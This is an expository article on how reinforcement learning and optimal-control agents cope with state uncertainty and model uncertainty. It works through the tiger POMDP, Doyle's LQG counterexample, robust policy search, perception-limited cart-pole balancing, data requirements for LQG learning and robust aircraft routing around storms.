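# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to state uncertainty and model uncertainty

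## State uncertainty and model uncertainty defined

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go, and engineers apply the same methods to robots, vehicles and medical treatment plans. Robustness is how well such an agent keeps performing when conditions differ from those it was planned or trained for.

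Conditions can differ in two ways. Under state uncertainty, the agent does not know what situation it is in because its sensors give a noisy, incomplete or false picture. Under model uncertainty, the probabilities in its simulator or planning model may be wrong, so it misjudges what its actions will do or how far it can trust its sensors. Both terms have exact meanings within one family of mathematical models.

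### The agent and the Markov decision process

Suilen (2025), in *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, uses the example of a car that must drive through a small grid of roads to a castle. Each cell of the grid is a state, and the car's actions are moves in the four compass directions. In the rain, the car has a 10% chance of sliding two cells ahead instead of one, so it sometimes overshoots an intersection and has to come back.

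*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The transition function gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The outcome of an action may be very uncertain, but the agent always knows exactly which state it is in.

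A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action. In the car's case a table with one direction for each cell is enough. The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends at any given step. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and the best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies

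$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big].$$

The best action is the one with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. If all the probabilities are known, a computer can solve these equations efficiently, and the task is called planning. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without the probabilities and must learn good actions from the states and rewards that follow the ones it tries. It often learns in a simulator, whose probabilities then take the place of the planner's model, including any errors.

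### When the agent cannot see the state

Now suppose the car no longer knows its position and sees only which directions the road continues in. Several intersections look alike, and so do all the vertical stretches of road. The car should drive south on one of these stretches and north on another, so a table that assigns one direction to each view cannot work. Memory solves the problem because a car that remembers starting in the top left corner and passing one intersection can infer which intersection comes next.

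This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation model $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Instead of storing its whole history, the agent can keep a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$ it computes a new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

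The sum applies the transition model to the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other three cells look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, except that a move into the wall at either end leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the three non-goal cells. After it moves east twice without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10 for the first cell, 0.16 for the second and 0.74 for the fourth. The fourth cell has the highest probability because an agent that keeps moving east without reaching the goal is probably already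 past it.

More information about the agent's past actions and observations would not improve a correctly computed belief. The agent can therefore treat the belief as the state of a larger MDP, in which the reward for an action is the average of $R(s,a)$ weighted by the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, so the reward the agent expects is the reward it will get on average. The agent is therefore not rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state, although it may seem to be.

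The answer fails when the agent's model is wrong. If moves in the corridor succeed only 60% of the time, the same two moves and two observations should lead to a belief of 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. An agent that still assumes a 90% success rate assigns a probability of 0.74 to a cell whose correct probability is 0.26.

### Ignorance of the state and ignorance of the model

State uncertainty is not knowing $s$, and model uncertainty is not knowing $T$ or $O$. A correct POMDP fully accounts for state uncertainty because it includes the slipperiness of the road and the noise of the sensor as probabilities, and the belief update uses both. An agent with a correct model may be very unsure where it is and still act as well as its information allows. The POMDP does not account for model uncertainty, such as the possibility that the 10% for the slippery road should have been 20%.

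Much of the literature instead uses the terms aleatoric uncertainty, for irreducible chance, and epistemic uncertainty, for missing knowledge, but it uses them inconsistently. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, count partial observability caused by measurement noise as aleatoric. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, call uncertainty about the state epistemic. Both usages have a basis, since the error in a single reading is chance, while the agent's ignorance of its position is a lack of knowledge that further readings reduce. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model. For example, a coin toss is chance in most models, but it would be missing knowledge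 in a model that included the coin's full physical state. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) holds that the two-way split is too simple for machine learning. "State" and "model" are safer terms because they name what is unknown.

Model uncertainty usually comes from limited data. Suppose an engineer tests a sensor 20 times and it is right 17 times. The natural estimate of its accuracy is 85%. The estimate would be the same if the sensor were right 850 times out of 1,000, but a standard 95% confidence interval would narrow from about 64–95% to about 83–87%. A model that contains only the number 0.85 leaves out this difference, which matters because, as Badings and colleagues note, optimal policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

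More data does not always help, though. Analysts often replace the single model with an uncertainty set, the collection of all models they consider possible. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that such a set does not necessarily represent ignorance that data could remove. Analysts have to make a further assumption about whether it does in a particular problem. If a road's grip changes with the weather, a year of measurements will describe the range of conditions very well, but tomorrow's grip will still be unknown.

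A wrong observation model involves both kinds of uncertainty. It is model uncertainty because the probabilities in $O$ are wrong, and it also makes the agent's belief about the state wrong because every belief update uses $O$. An agent that assumes every sensor reading is correct has the same problem. It is in effect using an observation model with 100% accuracy, which is wrong if the sensors are noisy or an attacker falsifies the readings.

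### The tiger problem

The tiger problem, the smallest standard example of a POMDP, illustrates this. In the version Kaelbling and colleagues present, the agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85 and the wrong side with probability 0.15. Whenever the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

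At the start the belief is 0.5 for each side, and opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. A second sound from the left gives

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

and now opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. Sounds from opposite sides cancel out, so only the lead of one side over the other counts. The best policy over an unlimited number of rounds is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead and then to open the other door.

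Now let the sensor's true accuracy be 70%, while the agent's model still contains 85%. An accuracy of 70% is well inside the range that 20 tests leave open. The agent hears the same two sounds, computes the same 0.97 and opens the same door. The correct belief is

$$\frac{0.70^2}{0.70^2 + 0.30^2} \approx 0.84,$$

and opening is worth about −7.1. The agent expects to meet the tiger about once in 33 openings and meets it about once in six or seven. With the cost of listening included, a round that should bring an average of +4.0 brings −10.5.

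The agent's error about the sensor makes it overconfident about the tiger's location, and the overconfidence grows with each sound that agrees with the last. In the agent's model, one sound multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, when the correct factor is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. The agent's odds are therefore 2.4 times too high after one sound, 5.9 times after two that agree, and 14 times after three. With enough listening, the agent would still locate the tiger, because the correct belief also approaches certainty eventually. The harm comes from stopping too early, which the agent does because it overestimates the strength of the evidence.

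Underestimating a sensor's accuracy does much less harm than overestimating it. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with a 65% accurate sensor, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard behind one door five more times than behind the other. An agent that follows this policy with an 85% accurate sensor listens more than it needs to, but it almost never opens the tiger's door.

### Averaging, guarding against the worst case, and playing against an opponent

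An agent's designer may know only that the accuracy is either 85% or 70%, and must still choose a policy. The table gives the average long-run reward per step for policies that open a door once one side leads by a fixed number of sounds. Each sound and each opening counts as one step.

| Lead required before opening | Sensor 85% accurate | Sensor 70% accurate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
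| 2 | +1.08 | −2.36 | −0.64 |
| 3 | +0.98 | −0.60 | +0.19 |
| 4 | +0.63 | −0.28 | +0.17 |
| 5 | +0.35 | −0.28 | +0.03 |

A designer who trusts the 85% figure chooses a lead of two. One who thinks both accuracies are equally likely can maximise the average value, $\sum_M w(M)\,V^\pi_M$, where $w(M)$ is the probability of model $M$ and $V^\pi_M$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under it. This gives a lead of three. A designer who wants the best result under the less favourable model maximises the robust value, $\min_M V^\pi_M$, and chooses a lead of four or five, which are practically tied.

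Averaging uses everything the designer knows and lets the agent learn. If the agent can see what is behind each door it opens, it can check the sounds it heard earlier and shift its weights towards the correct accuracy. Suilen and colleagues explain that when there are finitely many candidate models, the designer can treat the identity of the true model as a hidden part of the state. Model uncertainty then becomes state uncertainty, and ordinary POMDP methods apply. However, the designer has to supply the weights. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. Without any information on which values are likelier, they see no logical justification for reasoning about the mass with probabilities.

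Guarding against the worst case needs no weights, only a list or range of possible models. The objection is that the resulting policy can be too cautious. The policy with a lead of five gives up two thirds of the reward that a good sensor would allow, even if bad sensors are rare. Suilen and colleagues warn that a pure worst-case analysis may be far too conservative when likelihoods are available. For cases such as a drone flying in uncertain weather, they mention the compromise of seeking a policy that holds up on models covering, say, 99% of the probability and accepting failure on the rest.

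A plain worst-case treatment still assumes that the sensor's accuracy is constant, though unknown. The third treatment assumes an opponent, conventionally called nature, who picks the error during the run and may react to what the agent does. How much this hurts the agent depends on what nature can see. Suilen and colleagues give a small example in which the outcomes of two actions depend on one shared probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sets the probability without seeing the agent's action, its best choice is 0.5 and the agent can expect 75. If nature sees the action first, it sets 0.9 against one action and 0.1 against the other, and the agent can expect only 55.

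In the tiger problem, an opponent that must keep the accuracy between 70% and 85% gains nothing by reacting to the history against the policies in the table, because the lowest accuracy is always the most harmful. In general, reacting can help the opponent in a POMDP, since the agent's next action depends on what it remembers, and an error that is harmless after one history can be ruinous after another. An attacker can react this way but a worn sensor cannot, so treating the sensor as an opponent overstates the danger. This mistake is at least on the safe side. Kraske and colleagues prove for observation models that a policy that withstands an opponent free to react to the history also withstands every fixed error of the same size.

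### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proved bound on a policy's behaviour that holds for every error of a stated kind and size. For a simple example, consider the tiger problem with sensor accuracy $q$. Opening a door at a lead of two has a nonnegative expected reward as long as $(q/(1-q))^2$ is at least 10, which means that $q$ must be at least about 76%. This bound requires no simulation and covers every accuracy from about 76% to 100%.

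The certificate covers only errors "of a stated kind", so other sensor errors can give opening a negative value without contradicting it. The calculation assumes that the sensor is equally accurate for both doors. If a sensor is right 95% of the time when the tiger is on the left and 60% of the time when the tiger is on the right, its average accuracy is 77.5%, which is above the threshold. But after two sounds from the left, the correct belief that the tiger is there is only 0.85, and opening is worth about −6.6. The calculation also assumes that the errors of successive sounds are independent. If the second sound is an echo of the first, the two carry no more information than one, and opening is worth −6.5 even though each sound by itself is correct 85% of the time.

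Published guarantees have the same limit. According to Suilen, the guarantee for a robust policy holds in any environment that lies in the uncertainty set. Kraske and colleagues let the probabilities of known observations shift, but they exclude any observation that the original model rules out, so their analysis does not cover a sensor that starts to produce a new kind of reading. When the set comes from data, as with the 20 sensor tests, it contains the true model only with a certain confidence, and the guarantee holds with that same confidence.

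A bound on the expected return also does not guarantee the outcome of any single run. Even with a perfectly modelled sensor of 85% accuracy, the agent that opens a door at a lead of two meets the tiger in 3% of its openings. A certified policy can still be a poor one. An agent that only listens and never opens a door has a certified return of exactly −1 per step for every possible sensor.

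## Doyle's regulator: an optimal controller that tolerates almost no model error

In the tiger problem, a wrong value for the sensor's accuracy reduced the agent's reward. The damage can be greater on a physical system, where the agent's action changes the next measurement, the measurement determines the next action, and an error can grow with each pass through this feedback loop. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, proved that for any size of model error, however small, there is a control problem whose optimal controller fails at an error of that size.

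### The best controller for noisy measurements

Doyle's result concerns linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. The state is a list of real numbers, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and it changes from one time step to the next according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t .$$

The action $u_t$, which engineers call the input, acts on the state through the matrix $B$. The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves without any input, and $C$ describes what the sensor measures. Process noise $w_t$ pushes the system itself about, while sensor noise $v_t$ corrupts only the observation $y_t$. Both follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The aim is to keep the state near zero with little effort, which means minimising the long-run average of

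$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t ,$$

where $Q$ and $R$ set the price of deviations and of effort. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a special case of reinforcement learning in a POMDP, with the negative of the cost as the reward.

If the agent could see the state exactly, its best policy would be the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), $u_t = -Kx_t$. The value of a state is then $-x^\top P x$ plus a constant, and the equation for the best achievable value becomes the Riccati equation for the matrix $P$:

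$$P = Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A, \qquad K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A .$$

The noise appears in neither formula. The best reaction to a known state is the same however strong the random pushes are.

With noisy measurements the agent needs a belief. In a linear system with Gaussian noise the belief is always a bell curve too, and the Kalman filter tracks its centre $\hat x_t$:

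$$\hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + B u_t + L\,(y_t - C\hat x_t).$$

The first two terms predict the next state from the model. The last term corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected readings. A second Riccati equation, which contains the two noise levels but not the cost, gives the matrix $L$. If the process noise is strong compared with the sensor noise, $L$ is large and the estimate follows the sensor closely.

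According to the separation principle, the optimal controller combines the regulator and the filter as $u_t = -K\hat x_t$, with the same $K$ as for an exactly known state. An engineer can therefore design the regulator as if there were no sensor noise, and the filter without knowing the control objective. This deals completely with state uncertainty. But the filter uses the modelled $B$ to predict the effect of each input. If the real actuator is stronger than modelled, the estimate has an error that depends on the input, and the controller computes the next input from that estimate.

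### Gain and phase margins

A controller stabilises a system if the state returns towards zero after a disturbance instead of growing without limit. Stability margins measure how wrong the model can be before the controller fails to stabilise the system. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) describes the gain margin as the range of constant factors $m$ that can multiply the agent's action without making the system unstable. A weak battery might correspond to $m = 0.9$ and an unusually strong motor to $m = 1.1$. The phase margin is the largest extra lag, in degrees of a full cycle, that an oscillation in the loop can have before the system becomes unstable. The disk margin covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. A disk margin of 1.3 includes every gain factor from 1/1.3 to 1.3.

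A gain margin certifies stability over an uncertainty set with a single unknown number. It does not certify performance, so a controller near the edge of its margin may still perform badly.

In continuous time, the regulator with an exactly known state has excellent margins whatever the system and the cost. Let $\ell(\omega)$ be the complex number that describes how the loop changes the size and phase of an oscillation of frequency $\omega$ in one trip round. The loop keeps an oscillation going by itself if $\ell(\omega) = -1$. For the linear quadratic regulator with a single input, one can prove that

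$$|1 + \ell(\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency},$$

so $\ell$ never comes closer to $-1$ than a distance of 1. An extra gain $m$ would produce a lasting oscillation only if $\ell = -1/m$, and for every $m$ above ½ that point lies inside the forbidden disk. The controller therefore tolerates any increase in gain and any reduction by less than half. A lag alone would have to turn a number of size 1 onto $-1$, and the numbers of size 1 outside the disk are all at least 60° away.

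Engineers still rely on this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), on an unwanted rolling oscillation of aircraft, uses it to cover every flight condition in a design without checking each one separately. The controller also estimates disturbances from its measurements. At the yaw-rate sensor, where the estimator enters the loop, the upper limit drops from infinity to 32 decibels (a factor of about 40). That is still ample, but the general theorem no longer guarantees it.

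For controllers that act at discrete time steps, the guarantee is only approximate. Postlethwaite (2000) explained in an email that their margins approach the continuous-time values as the sampling rate rises.

### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's system has two state variables, one input and one sensor. With the unknown input gain $m$ written in, it is

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v ,$$

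where a dot stands for the rate of change. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, the process noise has intensity $\sigma$ and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The controller assumes $m = 1$. Solving the two Riccati equations gives the input $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, and the filter adds $d\,(y - \hat x_1)$ to the rate of change of both estimates, with

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

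The system and the filter together have four variables, and their motion is stable only if all coefficients of a certain fourth-degree polynomial are positive. Its constant term is $1 + (1-m)\,df$. Stability therefore requires

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

A heavy penalty on deviations makes $f$ large and strong process noise makes $d$ large, so the permitted excess $1/(df)$ can be arbitrarily small. If the controller knows the state exactly, the same system is stable for every $m$ above $2/f$.

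| $q$ and $\sigma$ | Largest excess of input gain, with Kalman filter | Stable range of $m$, with exact state |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 6.25% | above 0.50 |
| 1 | 5.6% | above 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.67% | above 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.0096% | above 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | above 0.002 |

As the settings become more aggressive, the exact-state regulator remains stable over a wider range of actuator gains, but the controller with the filter tolerates less gain above the modeled value. Even in the mildest case, an actuator 7% stronger than modeled makes the system unstable.

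The system's behaviour at rest explains this low tolerance. A constant input $u$ can hold the position $x_1$ at $mu$, and the controller responds to a constant reading $y$ with a constant input of $y \cdot df/(1+df)$. If the product $m \cdot df/(1+df)$ equals 1, the system can rest at any distance from zero. If the product exceeds 1, the distance grows. With large $d$ and $f$, the product is already almost 1 when the model is correct. The controller is still optimal because the cost function penalises deviations only through the sum $x_1 + x_2$, which is zero wherever the system rests, so returning the position to zero quickly would reduce its value very little.

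This cost function is unusual, as is process noise that pushes both variables equally, and a sensible engineer might choose neither. Doyle claimed only that LQG guarantees no margins, so engineers have to check them for each design, not that every LQG controller is fragile. Engineers had often raised the assumed process noise, or lowered the penalty on control effort, believing that this made a controller less sensitive to model error. Doyle warned that both steps make the controller in his example more sensitive. He added that stable systems can have vanishing margins too.

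The problem still occurs in practice. Each LIGO gravitational-wave observatory uses more than 300 feedback controllers, most of them tuned by hand. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) used LQG control to calculate the least noise that one of the mirror-alignment controllers could add to the signal. The optimal solutions were so close to instability that small changes in the instrument or the numerical calculation could make the loop unstable. To obtain acceptable stability margins, they combined LQG with H-infinity control, which limits how much the loop can amplify a signal at any frequency.

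### Policy search finds the same kind of controller

A learning agent does not solve Riccati equations, so it might find a more robust controller. Venkataraman and Seiler tested this in 2018 on a version of Doyle's system with a time step of 0.1 seconds, setting both the weight on deviations and the process noise to 1,000. The optimal controller keeps this system stable for input gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007. The system becomes unstable if the actuator is 2% too weak or 0.07% too strong, or if there is a phase lag of 0.07 degrees.

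The learning agent had a policy with a memory of two numbers and four adjustable parameters, and no access to $A$, $B$ or $C$. The search started from 30,000 random parameter settings and improved each with 100 gradient steps on the return. The best policy's control cost was 8.3% above the optimum, and it had a gain margin of 0.9633 to 1.0109 and a phase margin of 0.331 degrees. It tolerated somewhat more model error than the optimal controller because the search had stopped short of the optimum.

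The fragility came from the objective, which rewarded only performance at $m = 1$. Too little training cannot explain it, because Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the return and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, which in effect gave the search unlimited data for each policy it tried. In practice, such a policy could fail when moved from the simulator to a real machine, after slight wear, or on another robot from the same production line.

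The second example was a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow motion of the whole body and a fast, weakly damped vibration. The policy had a memory of three numbers, so it could not represent the optimal controller, which needs four. Across 25 searches, the cost ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072, while the disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. Policies with similar returns thus differed greatly in the error they could withstand, and an engineer could not have identified the more robust ones from their returns.

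### Noise from outside and errors inside the loop

Training the agent with added process noise makes it less robust in Doyle's system, where Venkataraman and Seiler report that the margins shrink as the noise variance grows. The noise leaves $K$ unchanged but alters the filter, because the best estimate relies more on the latest measurement when the system moves unpredictably. So $d$ rises, and $1/(df)$ falls. The strength of process noise also does not depend on what the agent does, whereas an error in the input gain has an effect proportional to the agent's action. That effect returns through the sensor, changes the next action and can build up. Training only with process noise does not expose the agent to this feedback.

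The margins do depend on where the assumed noise enters. Suppose the designer builds the filter as if noise acted only on $x_2$, where the input acts too. With $q = 1$, the upper gain limit is then about 1.08 at a noise intensity of 1, but more than 160 at an intensity of $10^{12}$, where the lower limit also returns almost to its exact-state value. Loop transfer recovery, which Doyle and Gunter Stein developed soon after the counterexample, uses this idea. The fictitious noise deliberately makes the filter slightly wrong, and the controller loses some performance but gains larger margins. The designer needs a model to do this and has to know which direction of noise will help.

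Venkataraman and Seiler proposed a remedy that needs no model. During training they multiplied the agent's input by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a random number between $-b$ and $b$, and maximised the average return over these variations as well as over the noise. A policy at the edge of stability does very badly when the gain is unfavourable, so the search moves away from the edge. They tried values of $b$ from 0 to 0.4, running 20 searches per value on Doyle's system and 25 on the aircraft. On both systems, the disk margin grew with $b$, but performance at the nominal gain got worse, because a policy that has to work for many gains cannot fit one of them perfectly. The designer has to decide how much performance to give up, and cannot do so from the return at the nominal gain alone.

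They had no proof that such training works in general. *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (2019) supplied part of the theory by proving that policy gradient methods reach the best policy for the varied system, even though the optimisation problem is not convex. The proof assumes that the agent sees the state exactly and that the random variation multiplies the state or the input. It does not cover noisy measurements, the case in which Doyle's problem arises. Randomly varying a simulator during training, known as domain randomization, has meanwhile become common in robotics.

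Turchetta and colleagues took a more direct approach and made the margin itself a training objective. They measured it by multiplying a policy's actions by different factors, checking whether the system stayed stable, and repeatedly halving the range that contained the limit. They tested the method on a small pendulum that a rotating arm has to balance upright. In simulation, they trained five controllers for return alone, five for return and delay margin (the longest measurement delay the loop survives), and five for return and lower gain margin (how far the actions can be scaled down before the loop becomes unstable). They then ran each controller five times on the real device. The controllers trained for return alone dropped the pendulum in 80% of runs, those trained with the delay margin in 32%, and those trained with the gain margin in none. With 2 grams added to the pendulum, the failure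 rates were 100%, 84% and 0%.

These are small numbers, and the advantage did not hold in every test. When Turchetta and colleagues trained one controller of each kind directly on the hardware, the return-only controller failed every run with 9 extra grams, while the one trained with the gain margin never failed. But with 5 extra grams and added motor and sensor noise, neither failed, and the return-only controller had the higher return.

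### Balancing a pole seen by a camera

In Doyle's example, a different controller would have had better margins. Some systems limit how robust any controller can be, and Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, studied what happens to learning methods as they approach such a limit. They simulated a cart balancing a one-metre pole. The controller received only the horizontal position of the highest point on the pole that the camera could see. The experimenters lowered this point by hiding more of the pole.

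Anyone who has balanced a broomstick on a hand knows that it helps to watch the top. When the visible point is lower, it becomes harder to distinguish a tilt of the pole from a movement of the cart. The linearised equations turn this into a number. Let $p$ be the factor by which a small tilt grows in one time step, and let $q$ be a second number greater than 1 (not Doyle's price $q$) that depends on the height of the visible point. Then no controller can keep the worst-case amplification of sensor noise below

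$$\frac{pq-1}{q-p}.$$

As the visible point moves down, $q$ approaches $p$ and the bound grows. The same quantity limits how much model error the loop can tolerate. If the loop amplifies noise fourfold at some frequency, a relative model error of one quarter at that frequency can make it unstable.

Xu and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent for up to 10,000 episodes with the widely used Soft Actor-Critic algorithm. Its input was the last 200 position estimates. For comparison, they fitted a linear model to recorded data and designed an H-infinity controller for it. The position came either directly from the simulator or from a neural network that read depth images, with a typical error of 0.03% of the range, or colour images, with a typical error of 0.25%. The table gives the average number of time steps the pole stayed up, out of 500, next to the lower bound that follows from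 the study's masses, length and time step.

| Height of visible point | Least possible noise amplification | Learning agent, exact position | Learning agent, depth images | Learning agent, colour images | H-infinity, exact position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 500 | 500 | 420 | 380 |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 500 | 500 | 252 | 296 |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 500 | 471 | 125 | 127 |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 89 | 93 | 81 | 14 |

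The two difficulties reinforce each other. With a 0.25% error in the position, the agent loses 80 steps when it observes the tip and 375 when it observes a point at 0.8 metres. Learning also took longer when the observed point was lower. Xu and colleagues suspect that near the limit only almost perfect policies receive any informative reward, so the agent has little to learn from, but they did not test this.

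The task was still possible at 0.7 metres, despite the collapse there. When the experimenters fitted the linear model to the complete state instead of the position alone, the resulting H-infinity controller, running on colour images at this height, recovered from starting tilts of up to 6.3 degrees. The training episodes began with tilts of less than 3 degrees. The learning agent had not found a workable controller in 10,000 episodes.

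### How much data a fragile system needs

The cart-pole results suggest that systems where a small model error does great harm also take a lot of data to learn. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved this for linear systems in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. In their setting, a learner receives $N$ recorded runs of a system with an unknown parameter $\theta$, such as the strength of its actuator, and must produce a controller. The excess cost is this controller's cost minus the optimal cost for the true $\theta$.

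Two quantities determine it. The first, $H$, measures how sharply the cost rises when one designs the optimal controller for a slightly wrong $\theta$. The second is the Fisher information $I$, which measures how much one run reveals about $\theta$. If a learner estimates $\theta$ by $\hat\theta$ and designs the controller accordingly, the excess cost is about $\tfrac12 H(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$. The best estimates have a mean squared error of about $1/(NI)$, so the average excess cost is about

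$$\frac{H}{2NI}.$$

Lee and colleagues showed that no other way of using the data can do much better. For any algorithm and large enough $N$, the average excess cost is at least $H/(4NI)$ for the least favourable parameter in a small neighbourhood. With several unknown parameters, the trace of the matrix product $HI^{-1}$ replaces $H/I$. An unknown parameter therefore adds little excess cost if the cost hardly depends on it or if it can be estimated quickly from the data.

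Their main example is a discrete-time relative of Doyle's system, in which $\theta$ is the input gain, with a true value of 1. A single number $\rho$ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the price of effort. As $\rho$ becomes small,

$$H \approx 2048\,\rho^{-3/2},$$

while the Fisher information under a fixed stabilising policy tends to a constant. If $\rho$ falls to a hundredth, the learner needs a thousand times as much data for the same excess cost, although the cost of the optimal controller hardly changes. A better sensor thus makes the system harder to learn, because the optimal controller uses the better readings to act more aggressively. Lee and colleagues call the example contrived, but they see similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly to inputs in some directions and weakly in others.

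The effect also occurs in a stable variant of the system, where $H \approx 2.53\,\rho^{-3/2}$. The constant is far smaller, but the growth rate is the same. When the state is known exactly, $H$ grows only as $\rho^{-1/2}$, so reducing $\rho$ a hundredfold requires ten times the data. Even this version loses its tolerance for excess gain as $\rho$ approaches zero, which shows that the classical guarantee for exact-state control does not carry over to every discrete-time system.

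Reinforcement learning usually handles incomplete observations by history stacking, which gives the policy a list of recent observations instead of only the latest. The cart-pole experiment does this with 200 position estimates. A history helps the agent infer the state, but it adds nothing to the information about $\theta$ in the recorded runs. The lower bound holds for every procedure that turns the recorded data into a permitted controller, including procedures that stack observations. Permitted controllers are linear and fixed after training, so the theorem does not cover a policy that keeps estimating the actuator's strength while it runs.

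The simplest procedure achieves $H/(2NI)$. It fits the most likely model to the data and plans as if that model were exactly right. Lee and colleagues conclude that this is asymptotically optimal in the amount of data. Their result is consistent with Doyle's warning that planning on a single model can produce controllers with tiny margins, because the estimation error shrinks as data accumulate and eventually becomes small even compared with those margins. Deliberate caution, such as fictitious noise, would then only reduce performance. With little data, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data may do better, and the theorem does not apply until $N$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the system.

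Extra data help only if they contain information about the parameters that matter. In another of the paper's examples, $H$ grows in proportion to a sensor parameter $s$ and the Fisher information falls as $1/s^2$, so the data requirement grows as $s^3$. The learner can add random inputs during data collection to probe the system. Inputs with a standard deviation of 100 raise the information nearly a thousandfold, but it still falls as $1/s^2$. Without such probing, data from a policy that is already close to optimal can contain no information about a parameter that matters, even when the agent sees the state exactly.

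The optimality result also requires the true system to be among the models the learner considers. Lee and colleagues give a case where it is not. In a variant of their Doyle-like system, two numbers describe the actuator. The learner estimates the first from data and treats the second as known, but the value it uses for the second is wrong by $\varepsilon$. Although the estimate of the first converges to the true value, the excess cost stays at a level proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$ however many runs the learner records, and this level grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero.

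## Routing an aircraft around storms with uncertain probabilities

Wrong probabilities can ruin a plan even when the agent observes the state exactly and there are finitely many states and actions. The standard remedy is to replace the single transition model with an uncertainty set, which gives a robust MDP, and find the policy with the best robust value. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) develops the theory and tests it on a path-planning problem. Garud Iyengar independently published much the same theory at the same time. *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty* (Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong) gives the details for a single aircraft and a single storm.

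The aircraft has 360 nautical miles to fly at 480 nautical miles per hour, so the direct flight takes 45 minutes. A strip of airspace 8 miles deep and 384 miles wide lies across the route, 160 miles from the start, and may contain a storm. The crew gets a weather update every 15 minutes and knows for certain the weather in the area it can reach before the next one. According to the model, a storm will persist until the next update with probability 0.80, and if there is none, one will appear with probability 0.25. The state is the aircraft's position on a grid and whether there is a storm. An action is the next grid point to fly to, and the aim is to keep the expected distance short.

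Dispatchers at the time treated such a zone as closed and flew around it, which adds 51.5% to the flight. The best policy for the MDP is to fly toward the zone, since it may be clear, and change course if it is not. The expected delay is 8.02% if the storm probabilities are exactly right, but Nilim and colleagues put the delay of the same method at 25.1% or more when the probabilities contain errors. Errors were to be expected because official storm forecasts then had a detection probability of 0.28 and a false-alarm rate of 0.75.

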